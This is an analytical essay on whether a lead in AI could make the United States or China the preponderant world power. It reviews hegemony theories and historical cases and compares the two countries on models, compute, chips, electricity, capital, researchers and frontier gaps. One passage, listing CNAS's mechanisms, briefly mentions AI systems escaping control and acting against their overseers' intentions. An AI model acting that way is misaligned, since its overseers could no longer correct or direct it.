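# Whether leadership in AI can make one state the preponderant power in the world economy

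## What it means for one state to be preponderant

In the study of international relations, a preponderant state is one whose economic and military resources greatly exceed those of any other. Political economists have applied the term mainly to Britain in the nineteenth century and the United States after the Second World War. Artificial intelligence (AI) has raised the question of whether a country could reach that position again, or go beyond it. To do so, a country would need a clear lead in AI over every rival, and would have to keep it long enough for the technology to change its economy. It would then have to turn that lead into a larger share of world production and capital, or more influence over the terms on which other countries trade, borrow and learn.

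Much of the present interest comes from what AI companies expect of their own products. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Adam Segal reports that many of their leaders expect models to keep improving predictably as they get larger. On that view, superintelligence (a hypothetical AI that surpasses people in every field) could arrive within three to five years. Segal adds that other researchers are more sceptical. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. The boldest economic forecast is in *The Free World Must Prevail*, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He calls growth of tens of percent a year plausible and expects the leading countries' output to dwarf that of the laggards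 within a decade.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Compute means the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models, and the amount of calculation they supply. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do essentially all the intellectual work that people do, though definitions differ. RAND Europe (2025) requires AI to match or exceed humans at "most economically useful cognitive work". *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington, requires only human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. Some economists also include physical work. AI that met the CNAS definition could change a country's output rather little, whereas a machine that replaced all labour would transform any economy that could afford to run it.

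### What a leading economy has, and what it does with it

Older works use the term "hegemony" more often than "preponderance". In *The Political Economy of International Relations*, Robert Gilpin (1987) adopted Robert Keohane's definition, under which a hegemon must control raw materials, sources of capital and markets, and must hold a competitive advantage in making highly valued goods. Each of these gives a state power over other economies. A state with a large home market can open it to friendly governments and close it to the rest. A state whose banks supply the world's capital can grant or withhold it in the same way. If foreigners also use its currency, it earns seigniorage, the profit from issuing money. The definition does not include armed force. Britain and the United States were each the leading military power of their day, but Gilpin thought they had exerted their influence largely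 through economic means.

AI fits Keohane's list most directly as a highly valued good. A lead in AI would not by itself give a state control of raw materials, capital or markets, so a state that led only in AI would not meet his definition.

A state can also be preponderant without using its position to lead, as the years between the world wars show. Here hegemony means relative preponderance (being clearly the strongest economy, though not stronger than all the others together) that a state uses to make and uphold the rules of the international economy. The economist Charles Kindleberger argued in 1973 that the Depression was so wide, deep and long because Britain was no longer able to steady the world economy and the United States was unwilling to. *A Really Big Question* (Cohen 2008), a chapter on the history of the field, lists the three tasks that Kindleberger gave to a stabiliser: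 to keep its market fairly open to imports, to lend long-term against the business cycle, and to supply short-term finance in a crisis. Britain's lending had moderated the panics of 1825, 1836, 1847, 1866 and 1907, but no country took on the role of stabiliser in 1929.

Kindleberger's reasoning rests on the economics of public goods. Countries that contribute nothing to a stable trading system still benefit from it, and one country's benefit leaves no less for the others. Each therefore has a reason to let others contribute. A dominant economy has the most to lose from disorder, so it may contribute a disproportionate share. This became known as hegemonic stability theory. Gilpin and Stephen Krasner, another political scientist, kept the link between dominance and order but gave the leader a different motive. In their account, it opens markets because openness serves its own interests, and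 it may threaten to cut off trade or investment to make others contribute. A future leader in AI could behave either way, and the theory does not predict which.

The theory's record is mixed. By Krasner's own account, it explained only three of the six periods of trade history he studied between 1820 and the 1970s. The economist Barry Eichengreen examined the gold standard, the interwar years and the post-war monetary system, and found evidence on both sides. Keohane objected that nothing in the theory of public goods limits leadership to one state, since a small group can provide these goods together if each member can see whether the others are contributing. He added in *After Hegemony* that international rules are easier to maintain than to create, so they can outlast the power that set them up. *Competing powers and global leadership in the 21st century* (2025) treats the United States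 and China as hegemons at the same time, with China supplying public goods related to trade and the United States those related to security. Gilpin conceded that with only two historical examples, nobody could prove or disprove the theory.

### Power over the conditions in which others act

Keohane's list measures what a state controls. The British scholar Susan Strange, in *States and Markets* (1988), was more interested in who sets the conditions under which everyone else has to work. She defined relational power as the ability of A to get B to do something B would not otherwise do, as when Germany made neutral Sweden let its troops through in 1940. Structural power is the ability to shape the frameworks within which other states, companies and scientists operate. A state can exercise it without giving orders and often without making threats. In Strange's example, the Soviet Union accepted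 the American system of dealing in futures when it bought wheat, because that was how people traded wheat.

Strange located this power in four structures: security, production, finance and knowledge. Whoever protects others from violence gains a say in their other affairs. Whoever decides what people make, where and by what methods shapes their societies. Whoever controls credit can give purchasing power to those who have not yet earned it. Power over knowledge belongs to those who can develop or acquire what others want to know and set the terms of access. Strange pictured the four structures as the faces of a pyramid, each supporting the others and none always dominant. After 1945 the United States was strong in all of them. Western Europe needed American food, machinery and dollars lent on credit to restart its factories, and the American atomic monopoly could not substitute for these.

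AI belongs primarily to the structure of knowledge, which Strange thought the hardest of the four structures to keep control of. The oil industry shows how such control can weaken. In the 1950s the producing states depended on foreign companies because royalties brought in more than any other income available to them. Once those states had learned the business and saved some of the royalties, they could partly challenge the companies. A state that rents out AI would have a similar hold over its customers, but they too might learn to do without it. Scholars of "weaponised interdependence" have since studied how governments deliberately exploit such positions.

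Strange's approach also produced a better forecast than its rivals. During the 1970s and 1980s most American specialists, including Keohane and Cohen, assumed that the United States was in decline. Strange called this a myth, pointing out that the dollar was still the leading international currency and that American service industries still held half the world market. Keohane later conceded the point. *Strangely inspired*, a recent attempt to revive the framework in modified form, values it for treating the structures as interacting parts of a whole.

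### Why leaders lose their place

Gilpin believed that a liberal hegemon undermines itself. Its investment and technology flow abroad and help other economies industrialise. At home, consumption and the military cost of defending the system rise relative to saving and productive investment. More efficient competitors appear, and the surplus that had paid for leadership shrinks. He thought economic strength ultimately rests on an economy's capacity to transform itself, more than on any particular technology or monopoly. On that reasoning, a lead in AI would last only if the technology did not flow abroad as usual, or if it made the leading economy permanently better at adapting.

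Power transition theory, which the political scientist A. F. K. Organski set out in 1958, starts from growth inside countries. States form a hierarchy with a dominant power at the top, and they rise through it as their populations grow, their workers become more productive and their governments get better at drawing on both. War is most likely when a challenger that dislikes the existing order approaches equality with the dominant power. *An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026) argues that the theory suits AI well because a general-purpose technology (one that improves over time and raises productivity in many industries) affects the demographic, economic and political sources of power. The argument is conceptual and doesn't estimate the size of these effects, but it implies that war between the top two states should become less likely if AI widens the gap between them and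 more likely if AI closes it.

### Two historical benchmarks

None of these theories requires the leading state to be stronger than all other states combined. A state has relative preponderance if it is strong enough to shape the rules but a coalition of the others would still outweigh it. It has absolute preponderance if it outweighs all the others combined, so that no coalition could restore a balance. Measured by output, absolute preponderance means producing more than half of the world total.

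The two accepted hegemonies show how far past leaders were from that line. The output figures below are economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, as tabulated in *Angus Maddison statistics of the ten largest economies by GDP (PPP)*, and correct for price differences between countries. The British manufacturing figures come from Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* and the course page *World Capitalism*, and the American share comes from Cohen.

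| | Britain, about 1870 | United States, 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank by total output | Third | First |
| Share of the ten largest economies' combined output | 12% | 39% |
| Share of world manufacturing | 20% in 1860 and 23% in 1880 (Macmillan); 32% of industrial production in 1870 (*World Capitalism*) | Nearly half |

When Britain was at its height, China's output was nearly twice as great as Britain's, India's was a third greater, and that of the United States was almost equal. Britain and India, which it ruled, together produced 28% of the output of the ten largest economies. The two estimates for manufacturing differ a good deal, perhaps because the Macmillan series includes handicrafts. That series gives China a third of world manufacturing in 1750, before there were factories. Both estimates show Britain making less than the rest of the world combined. Britain's influence came from its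 place in industry, finance and shipping, and from a navy that protected all of them.

The United States came much closer in 1950. It produced more than the next four economies combined, though the next nine together produced 50 percent more than it did. Cohen puts its share of world output at one third. Its share of manufacturing was nearly half, the closest either country came to absolute preponderance. War explains much of that share, because American industry had mobilised while fighting wrecked its competitors. By the mid-1970s the American share of world output had fallen below a quarter and its share of manufacturing below a third. The decline then levelled off, and the United States kept its lead with a smaller share.

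The historical record contains two cases of relative preponderance, Britain and the United States in 1950, and no case of absolute preponderance. Those who argue that AI will give one state a similar relative lead can cite these precedents, but the argument that AI will let one state outweigh the rest of the world has to rest on what is new about the technology.

### Why measures of power disagree

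Total output, or gross domestic product (GDP), is the usual measure because it shows how much a state could in principle tax, borrow or mobilise. The United States has a larger GDP than China at market exchange rates, but China's is larger when adjusted for local prices. Market exchange rates are the better guide to what a country can buy abroad, such as imported chips, while the adjusted figures are the better guide to the volume of goods and services it produces.

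Output per head measures how productive people are and how much remains once they have met their own needs. The lead in output per head often changes at a different time from the lead in total output. Broadberry and Fukao, in *The Cambridge Economic History of the Modern World*, show Britain still ahead of the United States per head in 1870 and behind it by 1913. Output per head is not a sufficient measure of power, however, because it would rank Luxembourg among the great powers.

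The political scientist Michael Beckley argues in *The Power of Nations* that population and GDP count a country's assets but ignore its liabilities. A government has to feed, police and care for its people before it can use what they produce for other purposes. Ideally, Beckley would subtract those costs before comparing countries. ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled* explains that Beckley's working index instead multiplies GDP by GDP per head, and that Beckley concludes that GDP alone understates American power and overstates China's. In 1870, for example, China's output was almost double Britain's, but its population was more than eleven times as large, so Britain comes out about three times as strong on this index. That ranking fits the two countries' encounters in the nineteenth century far better than the ranking by GDP.

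For 1950, however, the index gives the United States a score about one and three-quarter times the combined score of the next nine economies, using the populations of the time. That would seem to make it absolutely preponderant, although its share of output was too small for that. Multiplying output by output per head is the same as squaring output and dividing by population, which widens every gap between a large rich country and a smaller or poorer one. The index is therefore more useful for comparing two rivals than for adding up a coalition. Shares of world output can be added together, so they are the plainer test of whether one state outweighs the rest.

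Ownership complicates all of these figures. GDP records production where it takes place, whoever owns the factory. When an American company has a device assembled in China, the assembly counts as Chinese output, while much of the profit goes to shareholders elsewhere. Gilpin observed that the United States had greatly extended its power through its multinational companies, and Strange counted the corporations that depended on the American government as part of that country's structural power. AI widens the gap between where production happens and who owns it, since a company can train a model in one country, run it in data centres in a second and sell its services in many others. A count by ownership would credit all of this to the company's home state, which overstates that state's power if it cannot direct the company or tax its profits.

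### From a lead in AI to preponderance

CNAS's report supposes that AGI is imminent or already exists and asks what would follow for the United States and China. It argues that success by either country "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". The state would still have to apply its AGI to particular valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and CNAS expects that this would sometimes be unworkable. The report calls its method "informed speculation", so it is useful for identifying these conditions but not for estimating how likely they are.

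A lead in AI raises a state's share of the world economy only if several conditions are met. The lead must be wide enough to give the state abilities that others lack, and it must last even as rivals try to copy, buy, steal or rediscover the technology. Firms and public bodies must then put the technology to use. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that this spread through the economy, more than the original invention, has decided which powers rose. Even widespread use raises a country's share of world output only if the country grows faster than the rest of the world. An AI boom that raised growth equally everywhere would make the world richer without changing any country's share.

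RAND uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for an early lead in AGI that becomes lasting and self-reinforcing. Unless a lead reinforces itself in some way, the usual outflow of technology that Gilpin described would erode it from the start.

A state could also gain power without increasing its share of world output. If other countries came to depend on it for chips, cloud services or models, it could set terms for them. Britain in 1870 is a precedent, since its influence was out of proportion to its output. Such dependence can lead to relative preponderance and hegemony. It is unlikely to lead to absolute preponderance, because it gives the other states a reason to build substitutes, and together they would still have most of the world's resources for doing so.

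CNAS names five mechanisms through which AGI could shift the balance between Washington and Beijing. The first is faster growth and greater productive capacity, the economic chain just described. The second is influence over the global information environment, which Strange would have placed under knowledge and beliefs. The third is new military capabilities, which could protect an economic lead or frighten other states into resisting it. The fourth is large-scale misalignment or loss of control, in which AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, and the fifth is AGI's downstream political effects. These last two can work against the leader, since the country that deploys AGI first and most widely could also be the first to suffer an accident with it or a backlash from displaced workers.

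Whether a lead in AI makes a state preponderant also depends on whether its government can command the companies that own the models, whether anyone can pay for the lead, and how rivals act, since they may not wait for the outcome. CNAS examines separately the period when one state is close to AGI and the period when only one state has it, but warns that the two may blur because AGI may not arrive as a single or visible event. It recommends that American officials use a simulated crisis to rehearse when and how the United States would try to block a Chinese AGI, and that they prepare to copy or steal the technology if China gets there first.

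## Which state leads in AI, and in what

The United States has the most capable models, the largest share of the world's compute and by far the most private capital. China generates more than twice as much electricity, runs five times as many factory robots, and publishes and patents more. It may also employ more of the best researchers. Every other country is well behind both overall, though a few make things that are essential to both.

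The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares countries on investment, performance and adoption, and ranks the United States first on most measures, China second and the European Union third. The report also argues for the administration's policy, which it describes as "laying the groundwork for American AI dominance". Its national comparison omits electricity generation, patents, publications and factory robots, all of which favour China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* (July 2026) is broader and more cautious, especially about talent.

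The table compares the two countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by a Stanford University institute, provides the figures for models, publications and patents. The private investment figures also come from that report, as cited in The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, provides the figures for electricity and robots, and the Council on Foreign Relations those for researchers. The estimates for compute and chips come from two publications by the research group Epoch AI, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) and *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). They express capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 chips (a 2022 design) that would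 match a site's peak speed.

| Input | Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Notable models released in 2025 | 50 | 30 |
| Compute | One very large data centre in each country, November 2026 | Colossus 2: about 1.1 million H100-equivalents | Horinger: about 81,000 |
| Chips | Compute produced by the leading designer, 2026 estimate | Nvidia: about 25 times Huawei's | Huawei: about 4% of Nvidia's |
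| Electricity | Generation in 2023 | Less than half of China's | 9,500 terawatt-hours |
| Private investment | AI investment in 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion |
| Researchers | Employers' share of the world's top AI researchers, 2026 article | 32% | 37% |
| Publications | Share of AI publications in 2024 | 7.3% | 17.8% |
| Patents | Share of AI patents granted in 2024 | 12.1% | 74.2% |
| Robots | Factory robots in operation in 2024 | 393,700 | 2,027,200 |

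### Models

Epoch AI compiles its list of notable models by hand, choosing those that advanced the state of the art, mattered historically or were highly cited. A small university model on the list therefore counts as much as OpenAI's best. The Council of Economic Advisers instead counts systems at least about as large as GPT-3, and credits the United States with 154 of the world's 331 in 2024. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so that count is also a poor guide to who is at the frontier.

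In March 2026, the top American model led the top Chinese one by 2.7% on Arena, a website where people choose between two anonymous answers to the same question, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). The best models had ratings of around 1,500, so the gap was about 40 points. Under the usual formula for such ratings, users would prefer the American model in roughly 56% of comparisons. The Next Web puts the gap in May 2023 at between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points, which suggests that it has since narrowed, but the two figures use different units and are a weaker guide to how much.

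Votes on everyday questions can also understate differences on harder work. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that American models clearly lead on benchmarks for mathematics, coding and long autonomous tasks, with the best Chinese models several months or more behind. The United States is ahead at the frontier on all of this evidence, though its lead looks small on everyday questions and larger on demanding work.

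China now has the best open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and run. Chatham House's *Low-cost Chinese AI models forge ahead, even in the US* (2025) describes Chinese models as quickly gaining a following worldwide, and CSIS notes that Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen model for customer service.

Measures of popularity can miss the use of downloaded models. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a RAND study of website traffic in 135 countries, in which American models received 93% of visits in August 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek had raised China's share to 13% within two months of launching its R1 model, but the share later settled at around 6%. The study could not count firms' use of downloaded models on their own servers, because this doesn't involve visiting the developer's website. Stars on the software site GitHub, which users give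 to projects that interest them, are also an incomplete measure. American AI projects have received 30 million stars and Chinese ones 9 million, but many Chinese developers share their code on domestic sites instead.

### Compute

The most quoted figure for compute is the Council of Economic Advisers' estimate that the United States had about 74% of the world's AI capacity in May 2025. It comes from an Epoch AI dataset of clusters (groups of linked AI chips) that covers only 10 to 20% of the world total. The rest could be distributed quite differently, particularly if Chinese owners disclose less. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that even the American government cannot know how China uses compute without something like a rule requiring sellers to identify their customers.

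The number of data centres in a country is a poor measure of its AI compute. Stanford HAI lists 5,427 in the United States, 529 in Germany, 523 in Britain and 449 in China, but warns that the count ignores their size and computing capacity. Germany ranks above China on this count, although China is generally thought to have more AI compute.

Cottier and Bye therefore examined a single site, Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which is Huawei's flagship AI campus and one of the largest in China. They used satellite images to estimate how much power each building could use, based on the number, size and type of its cooling units. They left out one zone that had too little cooling for modern AI servers. Moving fans and water vapour showed which of the remaining buildings were running. They then used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips would fill the racks, allowing four months between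 sale and installation. They estimated that the site held about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C has about three quarters of the speed of Nvidia's H100, whereas Nvidia's B200 and B300 are two and a half times as fast as the H100.

The estimate of 81,000 H100-equivalents has a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Even the top of that range is about an eighth of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the campus will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. A country could make up for small sites by having many, but Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-centre regions and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

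Chinese companies also rent compute abroad, which a count by location credits to the host country. Citing the *South China Morning Post*, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) puts this rented compute at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about twelve times Horinger's capacity and close to Colossus 2's. A ranking by use would therefore put China closer to the United States than a ranking by location does, though China has less secure control over rented machines than over its own.

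### Chips

The American lead in chips is in design. World AI capacity reached about 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Stanford HAI attributes over 60% of it to Nvidia's chips and much of the rest to Google's and Amazon's, with a small but growing share for Huawei's. These shares are estimated from company revenues and analysts' reports, and are divided by who designed the chips, not by where the chips are or who made them. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes almost every leading AI chip. It is building factories in Arizona and has raised its planned investment there to $165 billion, but the Council on Foreign Relations expects the United States to have only about 28% of leading-edge manufacturing by 2032.

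Huawei trails Nvidia in both the speed of its chips and the number it produces, and Somala and Bye multiply the two to estimate a 25-fold gap. A large part of the problem is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI chip fast enough to keep it running. In the full study, Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73 times Huawei's supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese memory production grows, but its advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly three times to nine times. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as it could get at home in 2028, it would produce only about a ninth as much compute as Nvidia.

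Software also holds China back. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. The Council of Economic Advisers notes that developers trained almost all Chinese models on American hardware.

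Chinese chips are nevertheless coming into wider use. They already run some popular models and are beginning to train others, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. But Shilov (2026) reported in September, in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, that Huawei cannot yet make enough chips for its home market. With domestic production this low, China is unlikely to have a large hidden stock of domestically made compute, which lends some support to the American lead in the Council of Economic Advisers' partial data.

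### Electricity and factories

China produced nearly a third of the world's electricity in 2023. CSIS puts the increase in Chinese generation in 2024 at about 250 terawatt-hours, which is more than all American data centres used that year. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link* estimates their use at 184 to 231 terawatt-hours. Chinese data centres used about 140 terawatt-hours, or roughly 1.5% of the country's generation.

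At present, China cannot use most of its lead in energy for AI. TIME quotes an expert who calls energy the input in which the United States is least competitive, but it also identifies a lack of chips as what holds China back. The United States lacks power more than chips, and the Council on Foreign Relations lists energy, skilled construction labour and local opposition among the limits on building there. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) suggests that China's power construction could help narrow the gap. To do so, China would need enough chips to use the electricity.

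China's lead in factory robots is more immediate. It installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* (2026), and The Next Web reports that it installs them at nine times the American rate. These figures include robots that don't use AI, such as welding arms that repeat a fixed program, so they are better evidence of China's industrial capacity, and of how many places it has to use AI, than of its skill in AI. CSIS argues that China could gain a good deal of productivity from using AI in industry even if its frontier models lag.

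Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that American policy focuses too narrowly on chips, cloud services and models, some of which may become cheap commodities while China builds strength lower down the supply chain. If that happens, a ranking based on today's models and chips will overstate the value of the American position.

### Capital

American private investment in AI was about 12 times China's in 2024 and 23 times in 2025. The Council of Economic Advisers puts cumulative investment between 2013 and 2024 at more than $470 billion in the United States and about $50 billion in the European Union. American investment in 2025 alone was about 60% of the country's total for the previous twelve years.

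Comparing private investment alone exaggerates the American lead because the Chinese state does much of the investing in China. The Council of Economic Advisers cites an estimate of $56 billion for Chinese public spending on AI in 2025. Adding this to Chinese private investment gives about $68 billion, a quarter of the American private figure. The Council on Foreign Relations gives a much larger estimate, $900 billion over a decade, but it also covers quantum technology and biotechnology. Including American public spending would change the comparison little, since Stanford HAI puts federal contracts and grants for AI at about $20.4 billion for the whole period from 2013 to 2024.

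Spending by large technology companies shows that 23 to 1 overstates the gap in total resources. Brookings reports that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. The United States still leads in capital on all of these measures.

### Researchers, publications and patents

The sources disagree most about which state has more of the top AI researchers. TIME credits the United States with the larger share, but the Council on Foreign Relations reports that 37% work for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones. The Council adds that if the trend of the past ten years continues, top researchers in China could outnumber those in the United States by two to one by 2028. Such a shift from near parity in about two years would be extremely fast, so the projection deserves less weight than the current shares.

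Stanford HAI also says the United States has more AI talent than any other country. It counts about 220,500 AI authors and inventors there in 2025, against 50,500 in India and 48,500 in Germany. But the company that supplied the data identifies only people outside China, so the figures can't be used to tell whether the United States or China is ahead. They are more useful for showing change. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. More people still arrive than leave, but the net gain in 2025 was less than a tenth of its 2022 peak.

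China's lead in publications is probably larger than it looks in the table. Stanford HAI could not assign a country to 39% of the papers for 2024. Among the rest, China's share is about 29% and the American share about 12%. The survey covers only publications in English, so it may understate China's output further. The hundred most-cited papers of each year are a better test of influence than volume is. The United States contributed to 64 of them in 2021 and China to 33. In 2024 the figures were 46 and 41, with papers by authors from both countries counting for both.

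The difference between quantity and influence is widest in patents. China received about 98,000 AI patents in 2024 and the United States about 16,000. Yet American patents received 52% of later patents' citations to AI patents granted between 2010 and 2024, and Chinese patents received 30%. About 44% of Chinese patents remain uncited after ten years, compared with 19% of American ones. Citation counts are also biased, because inventors mostly cite patents from their own country and American patents, which are older on average, have had more time to collect citations. Patent law also varies between countries. China's 74% share of AI patents is therefore weak evidence of technical leadership, and its rise among the most-cited papers is stronger evidence.

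### Other countries

Several smaller economies matter to AI because each dominates one stage of production. Taiwan has the chipmaker TSMC. The Netherlands has ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits on chips. Japan produces about 90% of fluorinated polyimides and photoresists, which are chemicals essential to chipmaking. These positions give the three economies influence, but none of them has the models, capital and compute to lead in AI as a whole.

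South Korea has a wider range of strengths. It released five notable models in 2025, more than any country except the United States and China, and two of the three leading makers of high-bandwidth memory, SK Hynix and Samsung, are Korean. In 2024 it received 14.3 AI patents per 100,000 inhabitants, twice China's rate and three times the American rate. But it released only a tenth as many models as the United States, and with a much smaller economy it would struggle to match American or Chinese spending.

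Europe is strong in AI research but produces few frontier models. Its papers drew 19.5% of AI citations in 2024, close to China's share and well above the American 12.6%, yet European institutions released only two notable models in 2025. European governments committed about $3.7 billion to AI contracts between 2013 and 2024, nearly half of it from Britain. The Council on Foreign Relations says Europe hopes to be a "smart second mover" that gains by applying AI in robotics, health care and industry. The European Union is also not a single state, and its members differ greatly in their use of AI. Danish businesses are eight times as likely to use it as Romanian ones.

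The Gulf states have money, land and energy. Saudi Arabia has announced a $100 billion AI programme, and the United Arab Emirates is building data centres with OpenAI and Nvidia. Both projects depend on foreign chips and partners. The two states are also vulnerable to war. During the 2026 war with Iran, Iranian efforts to block the Strait of Hormuz disrupted the region's exports of energy and of the helium that chipmakers use.

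India has many skilled people and an unusually good base for spreading AI, because its government has built shared digital identity and payment systems that reach across the population. But it lacks data centres and a reliable enough electricity supply, and it had the largest net loss of AI researchers and developers among the countries Stanford HAI tracked in 2025. On present resources, India, like every other country outside the top two, could benefit greatly from AI without leading it.

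### Is any lead undisputed?

The United States leads in compute, chip design and private capital, and China leads in electricity and robots. These leads are so wide that better data would probably not reverse them. The United States also leads in frontier models, but by a much smaller margin. The ranking in research depends on whether one measures quantity or influence. Neither country leads in making advanced chips.

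On a few measures, one country accounts for more than the rest of the world combined. Chips designed by American companies provide well over half of the world's AI computing capacity, and China accounts for more than half of new factory robots and AI patents. A state that held all of these majorities would be closer to absolute preponderance, but the United States and China each hold only some of them and depend on other countries for what they lack. Nvidia needs TSMC to make its chips, and the industry needs minerals whose supply China dominates.

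A shortage of one input limits the use of the others. China cannot use its spare electricity for AI without chips, so for now the American lead in chips matters more than the Chinese lead in power. The chip lead depends partly on American export policy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping export controls, estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until at least 2028. With enough imported chips, China's surplus electricity would become an advantage in AI.

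## How long a lead at the frontier lasts

Since 2023, every model at the frontier has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. Epoch AI calculated these figures from data up to December 2025 using its Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. No single model has given the United States much more than a year's advantage, so it has stayed ahead by replacing its best models faster than China could match them.

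### The gap in 2026

Testers measure the gap in months by finding an older American model that performs as well as the new Chinese one and counting the time between their releases. The result depends heavily on which tests they use. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. It analysed the results with a statistical model borrowed from school exams, in which an AI with ability θ has a probability of 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)) of succeeding at a task of difficulty δ. On this scale, V4 was about as able as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 matched American models that were only two months old.

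The two results differ mainly because CAISI included private and harder tests. V4 scored 90% on a public set of science questions, close to the 96% of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5. On a software test that CAISI built and kept private, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI belongs to the government of one of the competitors, but it committed to its tests before seeing the results, so its figure deserves more weight than the two-month figure. DeepSeek conceded a lag of three to six months in its technical paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

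The newsletter *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports test results from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). On 70 tests of narrow hacking skills, V4 and Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, and the gap was somewhat longer on extended attacks. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, by Epoch AI's Edwards and Emberson (2026), compares open-weight models with closed ones. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the four-month figure is also a rough guide to the national gap.

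The lowest estimates followed Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3 in July. Ion Stoica, a co-founder of the Arena ranking site, said that open models had been six to nine months behind and might now be only two or three. That week an unnamed Anthropic executive put the company's lead over Chinese competitors at six to twelve months. Neither estimate is based on a published measurement. The Chinese news site 观察者网 reported both remarks, citing Bloomberg, in *“中国AI只差两三个月”，硅谷坐不住了* (2026).

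| Estimate | Comparison | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Chinese and American models, many benchmarks | 7 on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, nine benchmarks | 8 |
| DeepSeek, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4, its own assessment | 3 to 6 |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Open and closed models, many benchmarks | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking skills | 4 to 7 |
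| Stoica, July 2026 | Open models after Kimi K3, personal judgement | 2 to 3 |
| Anthropic executive, July 2026 | Claude and Chinese models, personal judgement | 6 to 12 |

Kimi K3 did much worse on demanding tests than its reputation suggested. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested it on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, where it reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in a web browser's code, it never gained full control of the target, while the leading models did so about 20 times.

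All of these estimates also leave out models that companies have built but not released. One participant in the forum discussion *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* pointed out that Anthropic was already using its Mythos model internally in February 2026, two months before announcing it, whereas Moonshot probably released its models within weeks of finishing them. If so, comparing release dates understates the American lead.

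### How the gap has moved since DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason step by step, in January 2025. A month later it briefly matched the best American system in Stanford's comparison, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). The gap did not close steadily after that. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models could handle software tasks of about the same length as the frontier models of late 2024 could. AISI estimated that open models were six to ten months behind in hacking through most of 2025.

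The gap then narrowed in the first half of 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models trailed American ones in performance by 9% in May and 6% in June, down from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous twelve months, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Between Kimi K3 in July and Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October, Chinese companies released only minor models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released major ones. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranks K3.1 Pro fourth on its index (*Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The commentator 佘 (2026) reports in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Artificial Analysis expected K3.1 Pro to become the best open-weight model once Moonshot released its weights, which would cut the gap between open and closed models from 12 points to three.

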